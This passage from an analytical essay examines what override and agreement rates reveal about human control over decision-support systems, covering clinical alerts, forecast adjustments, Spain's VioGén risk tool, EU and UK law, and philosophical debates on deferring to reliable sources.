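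Massmann and colleagues classified alerts by what the doctor ordered afterward, which is more informative than a click but can still be wrong. For example, they counted a switch to an opioid as acceptance, but they think many of the opioids came from preset bundles of orders and that doctors would probably have prescribed them regardless of the patient's genes.

The software's settings can also affect override rates. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The hospital reserved mandatory alerts for more serious problems, so doctors may have agreed with more of them. But an administrator could probably still lower a department's override rate a good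 deal by moving alerts up a level.

### The reasons doctors record

Some systems prompt doctors for a reason when they override an alert, which ought to show whether they disagreed with it. In the kidney disease trial, the most common reasons were that the doctor would repeat the blood pressure measurement (283 overrides), review the chart (188) or discuss the matter with the patient (179). These reasons account for 88% of the overrides, and none of them is a disagreement with the alert. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the record, sometimes before the doctor had met the patient. One doctor typed "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Doctors like this one may well have assessed the patient carefully later, but they had to respond to the alert first.

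The menu also influenced the answers. It had no option for doctors who thought the recommendation was wrong, so they had to choose "other" and could then add a comment. Several commented that the patient's readings at home were excellent or that the patient did not have kidney disease.

An override can mean that the doctor intends to follow the advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as recommended.

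A recorded reason doesn't show that anyone thought about the case. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alarm and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common reason there, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", accounted for 42.8% of overrides, but the record can't show how many of those doctors took any precautions.

A simulation in the Netherlands examined doctors' thinking more directly. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a thesis by van der Sijs (2009), describes how 18 trainee doctors entered prescriptions for six invented patients in a noisy room and under time pressure. The orders were designed to trigger 13 alerts, and the correct response was to override seven and make a change for the other six. An observer watched the trainees and interviewed them immediately afterwards.

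The researchers judged 63 of the 211 responses they could classify to be wrong in the action, the reasoning or both. In 12 of these, the trainee had done the right thing for a wrong reason. One trainee let a drug combination stand because another doctor had approved it before. Others promised to monitor the patient but named the wrong thing to measure. Three trainees overrode the second of two warnings on the same screen without noticing it. In a hospital log, all of these would look the same as an override by a doctor who had weighed the risks.

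### Judging overrides from the chart

Researchers can also conduct an override appropriateness review, in which experts read the patient's record and decide whether each override was clinically justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used this method on drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Even the most frequent overriders therefore usually made defensible decisions, though the practices had already removed many unimportant alerts.

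Other reviews have been much less favourable. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. A researcher extracted facts from each patient's record, a senior doctor judged the case, and a third reviewer helped to settle disagreements. They found only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate, in a sample that deliberately included many from doctors who often overrode alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. It also found more harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides.

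Park and colleagues judged the alerts as well. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed each of the 382 cases from the Seoul emergency department.

| Reviewers' view of the alert | Doctor followed it | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the patient (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Not relevant (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 93% of these alerts, and nearly all of those overrides were justified because the alerts were so poor. The doctors also seem to have had some ability to tell good alerts from bad, since they followed almost half of the relevant ones and about 2% of the rest. Two problems weaken this evidence. The reviewers' definition of relevance included whether the alert had helped the doctor, so they did not judge the alert and the response separately. They also often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts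 and 0.28 for the responses, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A bigger problem with using such reviews as evidence of control is that an inattentive doctor can do very well in them when most alerts are poor, because someone who rejects every recommendation is right whenever the recommendation is wrong. The reviewers found 353 of the doctors' 382 responses (92.4%) appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading any would have been right in the 354 cases (92.7%) where the alert was irrelevant.

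### Bad alerts or bad habits

When doctors override 90% or more of alerts, the alerts may be so poor that a careful doctor would reject nearly all of them, or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

There is plenty of evidence of poor alerts. At Mayo Clinic, eleven of about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert produced nearly half of all overrides. One was a notice that nobody had verified a new patient's home medications. It often appeared because the doctor had opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff saw it 303,166 times in six months and took no action 99% of the time. It would be odd to count these overrides as independence from the machine, since the doctors mostly just had to wait for a colleague.

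In Alabama, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress many of these alerts, but they also say that doctors may have been dismissing alerts automatically.

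Their own figures give some support to the second explanation. Doctors overrode 98.8% of alerts when there was no record of an earlier dose and 98.9% when there was one. The first rate should have been lower if they were overriding alerts because patients had tolerated the drug before. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was milder. Some patients may have taken the drug elsewhere, and the doctors may have had other good reasons, but the rates would probably have differed more if they had been weighing each case.

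Researchers call the second explanation alert fatigue, meaning that people who receive too many alerts start to ignore even important ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two accounts of how it arises. The first is that clinicians have too much information to sort through, and the second is that they respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

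The results fitted the first account better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. But a clinician who has already considered a reminder has good reason to dismiss it when it is repeated, so even the effect of repetition does not prove that clinicians stopped thinking.

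Wang and colleagues tried to measure habit directly. They gave each doctor a habit score, which started at 0 and changed after every catheter alert:

new score = old score + *r* × (*a* − old score)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and *r* is a learning rate. With *r* = 0.1, ten dismissals in a row bring the score to 0.65. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds by 64% to 81%, depending on the learning rate. Doctors at every level of seniority dismissed alerts quickly. Overall, they dismissed 72.5% of all alerts within three seconds.

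That is very little time to consider whether a patient needs a catheter. But the habit score is only a weighted record of past dismissals. Wang and colleagues controlled for stable differences between doctors and for how often each doctor had seen the alert for that patient, but a run of patients who plainly needed their catheters would still raise the score. A doctor who had just examined the patient might also need only a second to dismiss the alert for a good reason.

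Both explanations can be true of the same person on the same day. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, staff described alerts they did not notice, alerts they handled with mental shortcuts and alerts that took effort to interpret. None of them felt fatigued by every alert. A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts could therefore be considering some carefully and dismissing many without thought.

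### Adjusted forecasts

Overriding is also common in business, where people usually do it by changing a number. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software predicted the demand for each product, and the companies' planners then changed most of the predictions.

In three of the four companies, these adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Most of the benefit came from large adjustments, while small ones helped little and often made forecasts less accurate. A planner is unlikely to improve forecasts consistently without information that the software lacks, such as the date of a promotion. The large adjustments therefore probably reflected real assessments of the product, but the reasons for the small ones are less clear.

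One suggestion is that planners make small changes to show that the forecast is theirs. A planner who approves the software's number every week may worry that she looks unnecessary. This would explain frequent, small changes that are of little use. But planners would produce the same pattern if they were reacting to random ups and downs in sales, or if they had real information that was too weak to help much. The wish to show ownership also doesn't explain why upward adjustments were less likely than downward ones to improve the forecast, a difference that Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

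*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) partly supports the ownership explanation. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when they could change them only slightly. People seem to want some say in the result, however small. But the participants had no manager to impress, so the experiments don't show that people adjust forecasts in order to be seen doing so. A company could test this by letting planners sign a forecast without changing it. If planners mainly want to show ownership, they should then make fewer small adjustments.

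A planner who adds 2% to every forecast has an override rate of 100%. If she does this without looking at the product, anyone who knows the software's forecast can work out hers, just as they could if she always accepted it. In both cases, her own assessment of the product doesn't affect her forecast.

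## Low override rates in public services and what the law infers from them

Doctors who reject nine in ten software alerts can seem independent of the software. But staff in public services often accept nearly everything a system recommends, and critics conclude that the system is making the decisions. The most discussed example is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate how likely a man reported for violence is to attack his partner or former partner again.

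### The VioGén system

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports an assault, an officer fills in a form about the violence, the man and her own circumstances. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes a version with 35 indicators, which the officer marks as present or not. The program adds up the indicators using fixed weights and converts the total into a risk level.

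That level affects both police protection and court decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) explains that at the lowest levels officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time, while at the highest they may track the man's movements or guard her home. Prosecutors and judges also see the level. In February 2018, a woman in Castellón reported threats from her husband, and the officer's report listed the risk as low. She asked a judge to stop him from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because of the police estimate, and seven months later the husband killed both girls.

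Officers don't have to accept the program's result. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), published by the ministry, explains that at the end of each assessment the program summarises the officer's answers and prompts him to say whether he agrees with the automatic level. If he disagrees, he assigns the level he thinks right and gives his reasons. The book reports that agreement is usually very high, at about 95%.

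### Where the 95% comes from

González Álvarez and colleagues took this figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona, whom they also list as a collaborator on their book. Later writers have repeated it many times, and the wording has changed. The most recent repetition is in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions.

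| Year | Source | How the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | González Álvarez and colleagues | Officers' agreement with the automatic result is about 95% |
| 2020 | AlgorithmWatch | A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases |
| 2022 | Eticas | Officers keep the level in 95% of cases (in one passage, 95% of officers keep it) |
| 2025 | EDPS | An external audit found that officers followed the system in 95% of cases |

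The auditors had no access to the system's data and were quoting the thesis, but someone who read only the last of these works would reasonably think they had recently checked what officers do. Where they give the figure, none of these works reports how many assessments it covers or how agreement varied between risk levels. The ministry has also changed the form several times since 2014. After the 2019 revision, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled, according to a psychologist who helps to run the system. Officers may agree with the new levels more or less often than with the old ones.

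The ministry also seems to have narrowed officers' power to change the level. The 2018 book describes officers assigning whatever level they consider appropriate and mentions no restriction to higher ones. By 2022, Eticas was reporting that officers could only raise the level. The current rules, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) and in effect since 30 June 2025, also allow only increases.

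Officers who can only raise the program's risk level can appear to agree with it more often than if they could also lower it. Suppose that in 100 cases an officer thinks the level is too low in four and too high in six. If she can change it in either direction, she agrees in 90% of cases. If she can only raise it, her agreement rate is 96%, even though her opinions are the same. The 2014 figure is therefore not a reliable guide to the present system. Eticas writes that officers raise the risk in only 5% of cases, but if officers could still lower the level in 2014, some of that 5% may have been reductions.

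### Two readings of the same figure

Eticas concludes that VioGén is "in practice, an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight". It argues that officers treat the risk level as more than a recommendation and are handing their own agency over to the system. This is a claim about officers' thinking, but Eticas did not interview any officers. It interviewed 31 women who had been through the system and two representatives of a charity, and it surveyed seven lawyers. The interviews are good evidence of how the women experienced the questionnaire, which over 80% of them found problematic in some way, but much weaker evidence of whether officers had formed their own view of the risk.

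The EDPS is more careful, accepting that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but it thinks this also raises questions about whether officers are exercising their own judgment. It uses the figure to illustrate what an auditor should look into. Elsewhere it recommends a "presumption of automation by default" wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and build in safeguards accordingly.

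A presumption of this kind needs less evidence than Eticas's conclusion does. A police force can sensibly take precautions against officers who may have stopped using their own judgment, even before it has established that they have. The EDPS also gives a reason for concern that does not depend on the override rate. It considers a decision equivalent to an automated one if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, so in its view an officer's reason for agreeing matters more than how often she agrees.

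### The argument, step by step

Eticas moves quickly from the figure to the conclusion. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. Officers keep the program's risk level in 95% of cases.
2. Officers who assessed every case for themselves would disagree with the program in clearly more than 5% of cases.
3. So in many of the cases where officers agree, they have not assessed the case for themselves.
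4. When an officer adopts the level without assessing the case, the program has decided it.
5. So the program decides many of the cases.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Eticas does not defend. That premise could be false if the program is good. AlgorithmWatch reports a 2017 study by members of the VioGén team, which found that the program's area under the curve was between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that if one man attacks again and another does not, the program gives the first man the higher score about 66% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is respectable for predicting violence, and an officer who knows only what is on the form would have little reason to think she could do better.

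The record on killings is less reassuring. According to a leaked document that AlgorithmWatch describes, 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker (93%) had been rated at one of the two lowest risk levels. Eticas's figures for 2015 put 94% of all active cases at those levels, so the women who were killed were about as likely to have had a low rating as women in active cases generally. Fifteen deaths is a small sample, the form was meant to predict new assaults rather than killings, and protection may have saved some of the women at higher levels. Still, if the program's ratings then gave officers so little information about the danger of death, attentive officers had some reason to overrule them more often.

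Another possibility is that most cases are easy. In 2015, 68% of active cases were at the lowest level, 26% at the next and nearly all the rest at medium. Two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree 53% of the time (0.68² + 0.26² + 0.06² ≈ 0.53). Two people who both noticed the obvious features of a case would agree much more often. It is impossible to say whether they would agree 95% of the time without knowing what officers would have concluded on their own, which the form does not record.

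The fourth premise has a different problem, because the officer supplies the program's information. Some indicators require judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. Under the current rules, officers must check what they hear against several sources, and they can complete the form as often as necessary, for up to 72 hours, before the final version goes to the court. An officer who thinks the level is too low might decide that she had been too cautious about one answer, change it, and get a higher level. The log would then show that she agreed with the program.

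This seems to me the strongest point in the officers' favour, but it has a limit. The psychologist who helps run VioGén declined to tell AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. If officers don't know it either, they can decide what to put into the form without knowing how much each answer will matter.

### When overriding costs more than accepting

Officers may also disagree with the program's risk level but accept it anyway, because overriding it takes more work. In VioGén, an officer who agrees only has to confirm the level, while one who disagrees has to choose another and explain why. Other organisations require a supervisor's approval for an override. The EDPS also cites fear of the consequences of overriding, particularly if the system's recommendation later turns out to have been correct.

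A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be how sure an officer is that the level is wrong. Correcting a wrong level is worth *B* to her, changing a level that was right costs her *L* in blame, and every override costs her *c* in time and paperwork. If accepting costs her nothing, overriding is worthwhile only when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *c*

Rearranging gives:

*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*B* + *L*)

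If *B* and *L* are both 10 and there is no paperwork, she should override whenever she is more than 50% sure the program is wrong. If *B* rises to 30 and the paperwork burden is 2, she has to be more than 80% sure. Suppose she thinks the program is probably wrong in 20 cases out of 100, but is more than 80% sure in only five of them. Her override rate is then 5%, a quarter of the rate at which she disagrees with the program.

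Raising a VioGén level also creates work for the police. Under the Ministerio del Interior's rules, each level carries compulsory protection measures, and officers must reassess a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic added to their workload. If so, their agreement with the program depended partly on how busy they were, which neither a good program nor easy cases would explain.

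The third step of the argument is weaker if overriding the program is more burdensome than accepting its rating, because officers may have assessed the cases and still left the ratings unchanged. But this doesn't show that the officers controlled the decisions. If an officer thinks a woman is in serious danger and still leaves the level at low because of the paperwork, the officer's assessment has made no difference to the decision. Eticas would then be right that the program decided the case, though wrong about the reason.

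### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they could get. Advisers could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

According to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the program presented its results in a way that made them hard to check against each client's circumstances. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

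A national override rate combines all these situations. In one office, advisers may have thought the categories were mostly right. In another, they may have had no time to think about them, and in a third, the manager may have forbidden changes. The rate would be close to zero in all three, and in the third it would mainly measure obedience to the manager.

### Limits on overrides in criminal justice

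Some criminal-justice agencies in North America set limits in advance on how often staff should override the risk tools that help them decide whom to detain or how closely to supervise someone. A commonly quoted ceiling for juvenile detention tools in the United States is 15% to 20% of cases. Such limits are understandable, because a tool is of little use if staff routinely set it aside.

Evaluations tend to find that overrides make risk predictions less accurate. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that officers' overrides in the US federal probation system worsened the prediction of reoffending. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) reached a similar conclusion about a tool used in Quebec.

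These results are only weak evidence that officers lack control. An officer who moves someone to a higher risk level for a bad reason has still determined how closely that person is supervised. But some overrides involve little judgment. Federal probation policy lists categories of people, such as sex offenders, for whom officers may override the tool's risk level, and an officer who does so for everyone in a category is applying a different rule rather than judging each case.

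A ceiling on overrides also makes the agreement rate nearly useless as evidence. If an agency allows overrides in at most 15% of cases and its staff comply, the agreement rate will be at least 85%, whatever the staff think of the tool.

### Having the power to override and using it

Staff who cannot override a recommendation are in a different position from staff who can but don't. A Spanish officer who thinks a level is too high cannot lower it, so her opinion has no effect, however carefully she formed it. A Polish adviser whose manager prohibited changes had only formal power to make them. In both cases, an investigator can establish the lack of control from the rules and instructions, without knowing what the person thought.

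Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, is less clear-cut. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power to override the notices and understood enough to do so. But management set targets for the number of notices, which staff would have missed if they had used that power, and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

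An investigator may learn more from a few individual overrides than from the rate. If an adviser changed a category last month and the change stood without objection from her manager, she has some real power. If the manager reversed it and reprimanded her, her colleagues probably learned not to try overriding. A workplace with no overrides is the hardest to assess, because there are no cases to follow up.

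### What the law asks

None of the main European or British legal tests sets an agreement or override rate at which a decision counts as automated, though such a rate is relevant under some of them.

Eticas relies on a 2015 Spanish public administration law, which requires agencies to name the bodies responsible for supervising and, where appropriate, auditing their automated actions. As Eticas acknowledges, the law covers only actions in which no human is involved. An officer who fills in the form and confirms the level is clearly involved, even if she does both tasks badly. Eticas argues more convincingly that the law should require independent audits of highly automated systems as well.

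Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent. In guidelines revised in 2018, European regulators wrote that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule. Whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also wrote that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result.

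The regulators' second condition is the absence of actual influence, so their test involves more than the agreement rate that the word "routinely" might suggest. A reviewer who agreed with 99% of recommendations could still have influenced the result if she would have changed any she found to be wrong.

Police work mostly falls under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction, which Spain has put into national law, but the regulators' test is still useful for assessing VioGén. Officers have the authority to help a woman whose level is too low, but not a man who is under too much surveillance because the level is too high. On competence, Eticas reports that only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers involved in monitoring cases specialised in gender violence. Both facts seem more relevant to the legal question than the 95% figure.

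The Court of Justice of the European Union came closest to relying on a rate in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. It argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

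The court set no percentage, and its finding concerned only one kind of recommendation. Suppose that 100 people apply to a bank. Twenty have low scores, and the bank refuses 19 of them. Eighty have good scores, and the bank accepts 50 and refuses 30 for other reasons. The bank follows the score in 69% of all cases, but in 95% of cases where the score is low. The overall rate doesn't show that applicants with low scores have little chance of being accepted.

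By the same reasoning, the 95% agreement rate for VioGén is incomplete. A woman who needs protection would want to know how often officers raise a low risk level and how often judges follow the level they receive, as the judge in Castellón partly did. The officers' agreement rate doesn't measure how often judges follow it.

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the older test, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying the new test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not mention an agreement or override rate. The Information Commissioner's 2019 advice comes closer to using one. It treats a reviewer's routine agreement as a reason to look more closely,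 but the reviewer can still produce other evidence.

According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in a report of 14 September 2026 that the mere presence of a human is not enough, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. An agreement rate cannot show that a reviewer has met this demanding standard, because it does not measure how she reached her view. The committee's recommendations are not law. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on their judgment, and that the power to override provides little assurance if managers discourage its use in practice.

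Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or override their output where appropriate. Another article requires the organisations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include some in policing and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

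Article 14 does not name an override rate either. A regulator who saw an agreement rate of 99% might well ask whether staff were relying on the system too much, but the rate alone would not establish a breach. VioGén may fall outside the Act, because it is debatable whether a fixed sum of weighted answers counts as artificial intelligence under it. In its 2025 rules, the ministry stresses that the system does not learn from data and that its cut-off points do not change as it operates.

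## What agreement can mean, and why its rate cannot say

The European and British legal tests depend partly on how a reviewer reached her decision, which an agreement rate does not measure. A reviewer who accepts a machine's recommendation may have judged the case itself, only whether to trust the machine, or neither.

### Four ways to sign off a scan

Suppose a program correctly marks a small fracture on an X-ray of a patient's wrist, and the doctor on duty signs the report.

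She may have read the X-ray herself and found the same fracture as the program, which is concurrence. Or she may have been persuaded. In that case, she first took the thin line for the channel of a blood vessel, but enlarged the image because of the program's mark, saw that the line broke the edge of the bone, and changed her mind.

She might instead sign out of deference. She knows she is poor at spotting small wrist fractures, and she has read and believes the hospital's audit, which found that the program misses fewer of them than the hospital's doctors do. Or she may surrender her judgment, signing because a finished report is on the screen and she has 30 more to get through, without considering the X-ray or the program's record.

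All four versions produce the same hospital record, a correct recommendation that the doctor accepted. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced the person. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, they excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changed answers, and kept 22 papers from 729 search results.

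The four can overlap. A doctor who already expects a fracture when she enlarges the image may see one too easily, as the students in Koehler and Beauregard's experiments seem to have been drawn toward dates they had already read. Deference can also turn into habit. If the doctor read the audit three years ago and the hospital has since replaced the program, her considered view is about the old program.

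Some agreement fits none of the four, because people may accept advice they think is wrong when overriding it is too risky. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a 2022 paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, gives the example of a doctor who fears the consequences of not testing a patient whom an algorithm rates as high risk. If she orders the test while still thinking it pointless, she is neither persuaded by the algorithm nor deferring to it.

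### Agreeing anyway, without looking

The doctor who signs without looking at the X-ray may be very good at reading wrists. If the program had been out of order that morning, she would have read the X-ray herself and found the fracture. The program's reading replaced hers, even though it didn't change her decision.

The doctor surrendered her judgment on this X-ray, even though she would have given the same answer herself and the patient lost nothing. She had the skill to find the fracture but did not use it. She would have looked for herself if the program had given no advice, but different advice would not have made her look. If the program had missed the fracture, she would have signed that report as well.

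Professionals may often accept a machine's answer without checking it when they would have reached the same answer themselves, because the better a professional is, the more often the two answers would match and the less harm she will see from not checking. Suppose a doctor would agree with the program on 86 of 100 X-rays if she read them alone, but she signs all 100 reports unread. She made none of the decisions herself, but a comparison of the results with and without the program would find that it changed 14 of them, and someone could easily infer that she made the other 86.

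A doctor may read every X-ray carefully and still defer whenever the program disagrees with her. When they agree, she concurs, because she reached the same conclusion herself. But her reading never affects what she signs, so even concurrence does not guarantee retained judgment.

### Is following a better source a judgment?

The doctor who signs because of the audit is harder to classify, since she has thought about the audit but not about this wrist. Philosophers have long disagreed about how people should treat an epistemic authority, meaning a source that is better placed than they are to know something.

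In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends following such a source completely. She argues that when people reasonably judge that a source is more likely than they are to get the truth about a question, its answer should replace their own reasons for and against. This is called pre-emption. The doctor can still believe that the line looks like a blood vessel and use that belief elsewhere, but it no longer counts toward whether this wrist is broken. On this view, a considered policy of following a better source is an exercise of judgment, because the doctor has already reflected as carefully as she can on whom to trust.

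Baril describes a consequence of this policy in a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*. The reason to believe an authority does not depend on what it believes, so if it had believed the opposite, the follower would have had reason to believe that instead. A doctor who is right to defer when the program reports a fracture should therefore also have deferred if it had reported none. If the program is wrong about a wrist, Zagzebski's conscientious follower and the doctor who has stopped thinking may sign the same mistaken report.

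The main argument for pre-emption, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, can be put in numbers. Suppose the program reads 95% of X-rays correctly, the doctor reads 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 14 X-rays in 100, and the program will be right on 9.5 of those on average, so each time the doctor holds out, she lowers her odds of being right. If she makes up her own mind first and then gives way on a random half of the disagreements, she will be right 92.5% of the time. If she always gives way, she will be right 95% of the time.

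In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) criticizes both this argument and the policy. Raz assumes that the person has no other relevant information, but a doctor often does. She may have pressed on the wrist and found exactly where it hurts. If she could use that to identify when to keep her own answer over the program's, she could be right more often than the program, and in the ideal case she would be right 99.5% of the time. Lackey argues more generally that someone who follows an authority except when she knows it is wrong will do better than someone who always follows it.

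Lackey also argues that always following a source does not require pre-emption. Zagzebski had cited experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and the subject predicts the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, and if they spread those choices at random, they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Lackey replies that people could do as well as the rats by weighing the evidence before each prediction and always finding that green was more likely. Their choices would then be the same as those of someone who never weighed the evidence.

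Lackey's most important objection for the doctor's case concerns absurd advice. Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose physician told her to take 4,000 pills an hour would stop treating the physician as an authority. Lackey answers that the instruction seems absurd only because of other things the patient believes, so the patient must still be weighing it against those beliefs. Likewise, if the program reports a fracture in the left wrist of a patient who came in with a swollen right one, a doctor can notice the mistake only by using her own evidence about the patient.

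Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that the pre-emption theory runs into particular trouble when a person and an authority already share a belief, perhaps for the same reasons. A doctor who had found the fracture herself would have to replace what she saw with the program's report as her reason for believing it was there. Her concurrence would become deference, and it is hard to see what she would gain.

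Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisors, whose opinions are weighed with the other evidence. She points out that jurors would be largely unnecessary if they had to treat expert witnesses as authorities. She also describes an oncologist who was away when a patient's test results arrived. A competent colleague tells the oncologist only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and she gives it to the patient as her own finding. The diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks the oncologist is in no position to assert it as an expert, because she could not answer questions about it. A doctor who signs the program's report without looking at the X-ray is in much the same position.

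Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this side of the dispute to machines. He argues that a user should normally follow a system of proven reliability, but should hold back or reconsider in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
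- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

A doctor following this rule would still sign most of a good program's reports. She could check for recurring errors by reading the audit, but she is unlikely to find something the program missed unless she looks at the X-ray or the patient. Lange adds that machines give fewer warning signs than human experts, since they don't hesitate or express self-doubt, and that specialists who always defer may lose the skill needed to challenge a mistake.

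The dispute affects how to interpret a weight of advice of 1. Suppose the doctor measures the gap between two pieces of bone at 1 millimetre, sees the program's figure of 2 and writes 2. If she has good reason to trust the program's measurements over her own, this is the rational response on Zagzebski's theory, and writing 1.6 would be a mistake. Lackey's theory also allows a weight of 1, possibly in every case, provided the doctor considered her own measurement each time and the program's figure outweighed it.

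Someone who thinks retained judgment requires an assessment of the case would also want to know whether the doctor measured again or checked where the program had placed its markers. A weight of 1 in every case would be more worrying on this view, because it would mean that her own measurements had never changed a figure. She might still have rejected a plainly wrong figure if the program had produced one. So on any of these views, a weight of 1 neither proves that she gave up her judgment nor rules it out.

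Zagzebski makes a good case that deference can be rational, but it does not follow that the doctor controls the decision about this wrist. The doctor chooses which source to trust and can withdraw that trust. If she contributes nothing else, the hospital could make the same choice once for every wrist and do without her signature. She signs because of the program's record. That is a better reason than the one the EDPS warns about, that a machine produced the output, but it still isn't about the patient.

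### Two decisions for every case

Leaving motives aside, the influence of advice on a single case depends on what the person would decide without it and what she would decide with it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, sort cases into four cells by whether each decision matches the machine's recommendation. The last two columns below show how 100 X-rays might fall into these cells for two invented doctors.

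| Without the advice | With the advice | Cell | Wang and Baiocchi's term | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Agrees either way | Always aligned | 88 | 58 |
| Differs | Matches | Moved toward | Yielding | 2 | 32 |
| Matches | Differs | Moved away | Contrarian | 0 | 2 |
| Differs | Differs | Holds out | Never aligned | 10 | 8 |

The agreement rate adds the first two rows:

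agreement rate = agrees either way + moved toward

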